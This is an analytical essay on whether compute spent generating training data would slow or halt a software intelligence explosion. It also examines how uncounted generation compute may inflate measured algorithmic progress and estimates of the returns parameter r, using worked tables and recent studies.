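Cunningham and colleagues come closest. In the fullest version of their model, better AI raises economic output (or one company's revenue), which pays for more data, which improves AI further. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a 1% improvement in AI raised output by 0.5%, 1% more output raised data by 1%, and 1% more data improved AI by 0.2%, the loop's strength would be 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.1. The strengths of all the loops must add up to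 more than 1 to sustain acceleration.

This loop depends on money, so it would do little in an explosion that lasted months and made no use of new revenue. To represent data that a company generates on its own chips, the model would need to make data depend on both inference compute and AI capabilities, since more capable AIs write better data. The model would then include the benefit of data generation as well as the compute it uses. Cunningham and colleagues leave a separate research sector for data to future work.

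The rest of the analysis therefore has to extend these models. The extensions below use round numbers and are illustrations, not forecasts.

### A constant share of the chips

Suppose data generation always takes 22% of a company's research hardware. (Dean's forecast for late 2027 is 22% of all the company's compute.) Suppose also that research output is proportional to the square root of hardware, so that four times as many chips produce twice as much research. The other 78% of the chips then produce √0.78, or about 88%, as much research as all of them would. Progress is about 12% slower, and every stage of the explosion takes about 13% longer.

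The square root is a fairly reasonable simplification. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, cutting the chips for AI researchers and for experiments by 22% each would slow progress by 14%.

| Share of research hardware used for generation | Slowdown | Extra time for each stage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 22% | 12% | 13% |
| 47% | 27% | 37% |
| 75% | 50% | 100% |

The 47% in the table is close to the highest share in Dean's forecast if rollouts count as data generation.

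In every row, k is smaller but r is unchanged. If the pace of progress would have doubled after five software doublings, it still does so even with data generation. This is the mathematical version of Davidson's argument, in Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks, that an equally large handicap at every stage can't stop progress from accelerating. Data generation would have to take three-quarters of the research hardware to double the length of the explosion. Davidson expects all data problems together to lengthen it by about that much at most.

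The table compares each share with a case where generating data takes no compute. But companies already generate data, and their current pace of progress reflects that, so only an increase in the share would slow them down. If the share rose from 20% to 40% and stayed there, progress would be about 13% slower.

A constant share is harmless because it affects only the speed of research. A problem that reduced how much software improves for a given amount of research would be much more serious. Davidson's example is that some new training methods work best on larger runs, so progress might have been only half as fast if training compute had never grown. That would halve r from 1.25 to 0.625, which is too low for acceleration. He considers this a shortage of compute rather than data, since it would occur however much data the company had.

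### An extra step before each new model

Generating data could also delay progress by holding up the training of each new model. Davidson studied a similar delay, the time it takes to train each model from scratch, in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025).

He treats progress as a cycle of improving the software and then training a model with it. To double the pace of the cycle, a company has to halve the time that each step takes. He estimates very roughly that research becomes twice as fast after five software doublings. To shorten the training run, the company gives up some improvement in capability and uses a sixth doubling to train an equally good model with half the compute. This takes half the time if the work can be spread over the same number of chips. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings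 instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

Now add a third step, in which the company generates a new dataset before each training run. If halving the time for this step takes a doubling of its own, six becomes seven. The formula for N can be turned around to give the value of r that would produce the same acceleration in the standard model:

effective r = N / (N − 1)

By this formula, r falls from 1.25 to 1.2 with retraining, and to about 1.17 with data generation as well. The table repeats the calculation for other values of r. The last two columns show the time to infinity if software starts out doubling every month.

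| r | N | N with retraining | N with retraining and generation | Effective r with both | Months without extra steps | Months with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1.17 | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 1.08 | 15.9 | 18.8 |

The two extra steps add about three months in every row, which is the largest proportional delay for the fastest explosions. They never stop acceleration, because N/(N − 1) is above 1 however large N becomes.

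Seven doublings may be too many. An improvement that halves the compute for a forward pass speeds up both generation and training, so one doubling might shorten both steps. A company could also generate data for its next model while the current one trains. In reinforcement learning, data generation is hardly a separate step, since the model produces its rollouts during training.

### Why Davidson's simulations show a longer delay

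Davidson also simulated an explosion, and retraining delayed it by much more than 20%. In one run, the time to infinity rose from 5 months to 16, assuming that the pace doubles after three software doublings rather than five and that the first training run takes 100 days.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run of 30 days | Months with retraining, first run of 100 days |
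|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The simulated company keeps training the same model with better and better methods instead of starting each model from scratch. Its AI researchers become more productive as the model's total effective training compute grows. This total grows slowly at first because the company has already put 100 days of training into the model. After 60 days, it is only 1.6 times what it was at the start, even though each new FLOP contributes as much as four did at the start. If no retraining were needed, the researchers would benefit from the better methods immediately.

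The delay is longer mainly because the simulation begins when software progress is already about ten times as fast as today but training runs still take as long as they do now. In the theoretical version, the company has been shortening its runs all along, so they are already short when progress becomes that fast. Davidson thinks the simulation is more realistic if AI systems take over research suddenly, and the theoretical version if they take over gradually.

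The same distinction would apply to data. A company that suddenly automated its research might still need weeks to generate each new dataset. If a month of data generation had the same effect as an extra month of initial training, it might add about two months to the 16-month simulation. This estimate is only a guess based on the difference between the 30-day and 100-day cases.

Davidson and Houlden later added retraining to their own model and found almost no effect. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without. One reason is that progress slows down in many of the model's cases. A company can then let its training runs get longer again, so retraining makes the slowdown more gradual too.

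### Steps that can't get any shorter

All this assumes that a company can keep shortening every step. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time", as biologists do for the time between parents and offspring. He shows that if this time can't fall below some minimum, software can't improve infinitely in a finite time, however much it improves on each trip. The same can be true even if the time keeps shrinking. If the second trip takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on, the total time still grows without limit.

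Progress can still accelerate under these conditions, as long as each trip brings a larger proportional improvement than the last. In one of Ord's examples, each trip adds the square of the current level, so a starting level of 2 rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806. The level grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite. A minimum loop time therefore rules out the most extreme forms of an intelligence explosion, but not necessarily a dramatic one.

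Data generation could set a minimum time for each round of the feedback loop. More chips do little to speed up a single long attempt at a task, and if the attempt includes a two-day experiment, the company has to wait two days for the result. Better software may eventually shorten both attempts and experiments, but they may also get longer as companies train models on harder tasks.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model with a single delay between an improvement in AI capability and the resulting increase in research productivity. That delay would include time spent waiting for training data, along with time for training, testing and deployment.

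### A need for data that grows with software

Whether data generation takes a constant share of compute or adds an extra step, the compute needed for each advance doesn't outgrow what the company can supply. It might if better models could learn only from much harder tasks.

Suppose the number of tokens a company has to generate for each step of progress grows as A^d, where A is the level of its software, and the number it can generate per chip-hour grows as A^h. If d is 0.5, for example, the company needs twice as many tokens per step each time A quadruples. With a fixed number of chips for generation, the number of steps it can supply with data each month grows as A^(h − d).

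Research also needs labour and experiments. A common way to combine several inputs is to raise each one to a weight and multiply the results:

rate of research = constant × labour^a × experiments^b × data supply^c

The weights a, b and c add up to 1. AI labour grows in proportion to A, and compute for experiments stays fixed. The rate of research therefore grows as A^s, where:

s = a + c(h − d)

Putting this into the standard model in place of kA gives:

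growth rate of software = rk × A^(s − 1/r)

Progress now accelerates only if r × s is above 1. Here r is the return to all research inputs combined, so it isn't comparable to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, which already includes the weight of labour. Suppose r is 2, labour has a weight of 0.6, and experiments and data have weights of 0.2 each. When data needs and inference efficiency grow equally fast, s is 0.6, so r × s is also 1.2.

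| h − d | s | r × s | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Pace doubles after 5 software doublings |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Pace doubles after 10 |
| −0.25 | 0.55 | 1.1 | Pace doubles after 20 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Pace stays the same |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Pace falls |

If d exceeds h by 0.5, the explosion doesn't happen, even though software progress would have accelerated with a steady supply of data. This could happen even if models don't train on more tokens, because each useful token could take more and more thinking and failed attempts to produce.

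If a company always uses its best model to make the data, and each new best model takes as much compute per token as the last, h is zero. Progress then accelerates only if the number of tokens per step grows by less than a factor of two each time software improves fourfold.

Davidson expects the handicap from data to be about equally large at each stage, which corresponds to d equal to h. Some evidence about automated researchers' data needs suggests a higher d, such as longer tasks with lower success rates, and some suggests a lower d, such as models that learn more from each example. This evidence isn't good enough to estimate either exponent.

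A company could offset this for a while by moving more chips to generation. Suppose it starts with 20% of its chips on generation and d exceeds h by 0.5. Tripling the share to 60% keeps the supply of data steady until software has improved ninefold, or a little over three doublings. Using every chip would keep it steady only until software had improved 25-fold. Long before then, the company would have too few chips for anything else.

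### How much weight data and labour should have

The weights matter as much as the exponents. If data has a weight of 0.05 and experiments 0.35, with labour still at 0.6, d can exceed h by almost 2 before acceleration stops. If labour has a weight of only 0.4, progress slows even when d equals h.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a way to estimate weights like these from spending. A company that minimises its costs will spend on each input in proportion to that input's weight. If a company spends a fifth of its research budget on generating data, which is roughly Dean's guess, the weight for data would be 0.2.

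But the same rule implies a much lower weight for labour than 0.6. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, running AI researchers takes 6% of the company's compute, data generation 22% and experiments 35%. If these shares reflected the weights of the three inputs, labour's weight would be about 0.1, and progress would accelerate only if r were above 10.

That reads too much into the forecast. Dean didn't derive his shares from a model like this one, and spending patterns are changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Dean also kept the 6% share low to leave the AI researchers enough chips for their experiments. If they would otherwise run short of chips, labour can't replace experiments as easily as the fixed-weight formula allows.

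### When other inputs can't replace data

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and growth in one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits what the company can do. The formula with fixed weights assumes σ is 1, as do Davidson and Houlden.

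Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for labour and research compute. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared changes in wages and chip prices with changes in compute per employee. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make the two inputs good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. With this measure, their estimate of how easily labour can replace compute fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all. In that case, AI researchers could accelerate progress only if new ideas got easier to find as software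 improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. They are cautious about both this estimate and their earlier one, partly because they had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training.

There doesn't seem to be a similar estimate for data. Labour can replace some of it, since a better researcher designs tasks that waste fewer attempts or filters source documents before a model rewrites them. Experiments can too, if they lead to training methods that need fewer examples. But if a model can learn a skill only by trial and error over thousands of attempts, planning the attempts more carefully may not help much.

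Suppose that σ is 0.5 between data and everything else, and that data again has a weight of 0.2. If X is the combined input of labour and experiments, D is the supply of data, and both start at 1, then:

rate of research = 1 / (0.8/X + 0.2/D)

If D stays at 1, a tenfold increase in X raises the rate of research 3.6-fold. A 100-fold increase raises it 4.8-fold, and no increase can raise it more than fivefold. If σ were 1, the 100-fold increase would raise it about 40-fold. In this example, an explosion could begin normally and then run out of data, producing only what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

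The strictest assumption is that nothing can replace data, so research can never go faster than the data supply allows. Suppose that labour and experiments together would let the rate of research grow as A^0.6, as in the example above. The rate then grows as the slower of A^0.6 and A^(h − d), once that one has become the limit. If r is 2, progress accelerates only if h exceeds d by more than 0.5.

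| h − d | r × s if other inputs can partly replace data | r × s if nothing can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The biggest difference is in the row where data needs and inference efficiency grow equally fast. Progress there accelerates if other inputs can partly replace data. If they can't, research proceeds at a constant rate once data becomes the limit. With an r of 2, software then eventually becomes only four times as good each time the total time spent on research doubles, so its growth rate keeps falling.

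Davidson's argument about a constant handicap therefore depends on how easily other inputs can replace data. Thinking for 50% longer about every training example is a constant handicap only if data production can speed up along with the rest of research. If nothing can replace data, efficiency has to improve much faster than the need for data grows. Otherwise, the extra AI researchers won't have the data to train models using their ideas.

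Tadepalli's model has a similar structure with different inputs. AI systems have to become able to do more kinds of research tasks and to do them with less compute. Neither kind of progress can replace the other, so the slower one determines whether research accelerates. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60–8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45–2.52), and both have to be above 1 for an explosion. The uncertainty is large, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

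An efficiency return of 1.07 leaves little room for data generation to take a growing share of compute. In the model, software gains increase the amount of AI labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply. If the company keeps moving some of those chips to data generation, it loses part of that gain. The return would fall to 1 if each tenfold improvement in efficiency came with a 14% cut in the compute left for AI researchers. A one-time cut, even of 50%, would leave the return at 1.07.

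## How uncounted generation compute affects measured software progress

The estimates of r in these models depend on how fast software has improved. Researchers usually measure this by how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls, and they leave out the compute used to generate the training data. If companies have been using more and more compute to generate data, software has improved more slowly than estimated, and r is lower.

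### The accounting gap

Suppose an old method needs 100 units of training compute to reach some test score and a new method needs 10. The new method is a tenfold improvement in software by the standard definition, which Epoch AI uses in a review of the evidence. In a footnote, Epoch AI warns that such figures can overstate progress when a student model learns from a larger one, because people usually count only the student's training compute.

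DistilBERT, an early example of distillation from a larger model, shows the problem clearly. It kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. By the usual measure, that is a 33-fold gain. But BERT had to be trained first, and training both models takes 103% of the compute for BERT alone.

Someone who already has BERT needs extra compute only to run it over the student's training text. By the usual formulas, this adds about 56% to the student's training compute. Unless the 3% figure already includes this compute, the gain falls from 33-fold to about 21-fold.

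That saving is real, but it doesn't show that a leading company could build a better model with the same compute. Epoch AI points out that if a company's largest training run so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce that level of capability with less compute but can't exceed it. Distilled models that take less compute to run would still help in a software intelligence explosion, since the same chips could run more AI researchers.

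Synthetic data creates the same gap. Suppose the new method's student needs 10 units of training compute, but generating its data takes another 40. The new method then takes 50 units in total, compared with 100 for the old one, so the true gain is twofold rather than tenfold.

The gain recovers if the same data trains more students. If generation takes g times as much compute as training one student, and n students of equal size share the data:

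true gain = measured gain / (1 + g/n)

The table applies this to the example. Its last column includes the threefold correction for chip time and assumes that the old method used web text that took no compute to generate.

| Students sharing the data | True gain in FLOP | True gain in chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 7.7 |

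With only one student, the new method takes more chip time than the old one. With 40, the usual measure is not far off.

Leaving out generation compute makes the measured yearly rate of progress too high only if generation has grown relative to training. If the old model had also needed four times as much compute for generation as for training, both totals would be five times as large and the gain would still be tenfold. Generation probably has grown relative to training, because a few years ago most training text came straight from the web. Estimates that count reinforcement learning as training already include its rollouts, so the compute they leave out is mainly what companies used to build synthetic datasets in advance.

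Uncounted generation compute also makes recent efficiency claims hard to interpret. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP, roughly half of what it took to pre-train GPT-3. If Magic had used four times as much compute to generate its data as to pre-train its model, and DeepSeek had used none for generation, the true gain would be tenfold.

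### How fast software has improved

Epoch AI's review collects four studies that mostly measure progress in pre-training: Ho et al. (2024), Ho et al. (2025), Scher (2025), and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025).

| Study | Yearly fall in the training compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
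| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simpler regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

Most of the ranges are 95% intervals, but Scher's, for example, is an 80% interval. The ranges are wide mainly because companies rarely disclose training compute, so each study relies on a small number of models. Comparing just two models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach the same performance would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year.

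In one of their statistical models, Ho and colleagues assume that every company has equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias their estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of what they estimated.

Epoch AI's best guess, which includes post-training, is a tenfold improvement each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

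### Whether the gains came from data

A tenfold improvement in software efficiency each year is hard to explain with new algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's software would be about a million times as efficient, but their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that better data explains a large part of software progress. The newer model Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this mostly to training data that closely matches the skills people test, including large amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions. But Qwen3 also trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't hold compute constant. Millidge admits to having no detailed evidence, and suggests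 testing the claim directly by training old and new designs on both old and new data, using the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026) describe an experiment much like this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while replacing the model recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the relevant one for growth rates, data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains.

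Their yearly rates are much lower than most in Epoch AI's review: 1.51-fold for data, 1.24-fold for models and 1.57-fold for both together. Small runs may miss improvements that only help at larger scales. But small models may also benefit more from careful filtering, because they have less room for useless text.

This experiment supports Millidge on the importance of data, but it gives little reason to think that generation compute caused the gains. Most of the collections were filtered from the same archive of web pages, and Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. Progress from filtering is limited, since a company can only select from the same pages so many times.

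Some of the progress from data came from paid human work. Millidge estimates that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI companies. The usual measure of software progress leaves out this work, as it does the compute used to generate data.

### Whether the gains came from larger training runs

The rival explanation is that some innovations save more compute as training runs get larger. According to MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, such innovations account for most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency.

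The main experiment, as Epoch AI describes it, compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so its advantage grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain from the old LSTM to the modern transformer exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of this comes from switching to transformers and balancing model size and training data better. The many smaller innovations the researchers tested add less than tenfold in total.

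If this is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from using a few old ones in ever larger runs. But no run in the study used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extrapolating the results by five orders of magnitude. For improvements in data, the study relied on published estimates instead of its own experiments.

Epoch AI thinks both explanations matter but isn't sure that either fits the numbers. It notes that capabilities have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

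The distinction matters when hardware is fixed, because a company then can't keep making its training runs larger. It could still improve its data, as long as the improvements don't need ever more generation compute. Patel and Han relay researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that AI researchers could speed up much of the kind of data work done historically, since it consists of trying different data and testing the resulting models. That work would take compute for experiments but little for generating data.

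### What the correction does to r

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate r:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

For an explosion on fixed hardware, the numerator of r should include only growth that could continue without more chips. Suppose the measured r is 1.25, but 30% of the past growth in efficiency came from using more and more compute to generate data. Removing that part lowers r to 1.25 × 0.7, or about 0.88, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Removing 20% would bring r down to exactly 1. If r started at 1.9, the top of the range Chan and colleagues cite, bringing it down to 1 would require removing 47%.

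Nobody seems to have measured what share of apparent software progress comes from uncounted generation compute, but the earlier example shows how large it could be. Suppose that over three years a company went from generating no data to using four times as much compute to generate data as to train one student. With one student per dataset, the total compute for each model would then be five times what the usual measure includes. If measured progress was threefold a year, or 27-fold over three years, the true gain was 5.4-fold. On a log scale, uncounted compute would account for log 5 / log 27, or 49%, of the measured growth.

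| Students sharing the data | Measured progress per year | Share of growth to remove | r, if 1.25 before the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 49% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 10-fold | 23% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 3-fold | 10% | 1.12 |
| 10 | 10-fold | 5% | 1.19 |

These shares are in FLOP. In chip time, with the same threefold correction, the shares for ten students rise to 24% and 11%. A 24% share would lower r to 0.95.

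Correcting for uncounted generation compute could change whether the estimates imply a software intelligence explosion, or it could hardly matter. The size of the correction depends mostly on how many models share each dataset, which companies don't report.

Davidson considers a similar correction for innovations that work better at larger scales. In his hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and a better one a year later with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company records a gain of about 3.3-fold. If it instead tests the new methods at the old scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold.

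He thinks the effect on r is small. This is less obvious than it looks from the two figures, because the growth rate falls by 24%, which is enough to lower r from 1.25 to 0.95. But he expects companies to compare their methods every few months. Training runs would grow less in that time, so the correction would be smaller.

More frequent comparisons would not remove the error caused by uncounted generation compute. If generation compute rises from zero to four times training compute, the total error is fivefold, however many steps the company divides the period into. The company could check for this error by training a model with its newest methods but only last year's budget for generating data.

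### Reasons the correction may be smaller

The denominator of the formula, the growth of research inputs, may also be too high. Some estimates of research inputs use a company's total spending on compute, which already includes data generation. If generation has grown faster than other research compute, leaving it out lowers the growth of inputs and raises r. For example, if the correction for generation removes 30% of the growth in efficiency, r falls from 1.25 to 0.88, but if it also cuts the growth of inputs by 20%, r falls only to 1.09. Estimates based on a few companies may also overstate the growth of inputs because they leave out university researchers, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly.

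Uncounted generation also can't explain all the measured progress. Epoch AI notes that some of the studies it reviewed tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and still found very fast progress. The exclusions may be incomplete, since developers don't always reveal how they made their data.

Past progress may have been faster than older estimates of r assume. Eth and Davidson pointed out that those estimates used a threefold yearly gain, which they considered too low. If the true figure was tenfold and research inputs grew as previously thought, r would roughly double. An r of 1.25 would become 2.6, or 1.8 after a 30% reduction. But this adjustment applies only to estimates based on the lower rate, and Davidson and Houlden had already raised theirs to allow for faster progress. Epoch AI suspects that progress sped up recently, in which case the tenfold rate would not apply to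 earlier years.

Some of the past gains from generating more data could also continue on fixed hardware, because better software lets the same chips generate more tokens. These gains would continue in full only if tokens per chip-hour grew as fast as the company's total output of generated data has grown.

Epoch AI's reviewer considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but doesn't rule it out. The reviewer weighed faster past progress against the dependence on larger training runs, but didn't separately correct for generation compute.

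### OpenAI's record of pre-training loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published rare measurements of log-perplexity for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. OpenAI tested the models on text from its own code, after pre-training and before any later training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents the results as a step towards shared safety standards.

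Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

The record and METR's fit both plot the scores against release dates, so neither counts training compute or generation compute. The scores could have fallen because OpenAI trained larger models, found better algorithms or generated better data. If OpenAI had its models write huge amounts of code to train the next model, that model would probably score better on this test, but the chart would not show the compute used to write the code.

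Forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a less dramatic explanation for the sudden change, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and trained a series of larger models. Much of the improvement would then be a one-time catch-up, partly due to more training compute. Consistent with this, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He also warns that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period.

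The record also leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gives Anthropic's own loss figures, that pre-training loss doesn't depend on that stage. The omission is large for open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity and found that newer ones still improved about 52% as fast as the best public models did overall (95% interval 35% to 75%).

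To estimate software progress from the record, researchers would need to know how much compute OpenAI used to train each model, how much it used to generate the data, and how many models shared that data.
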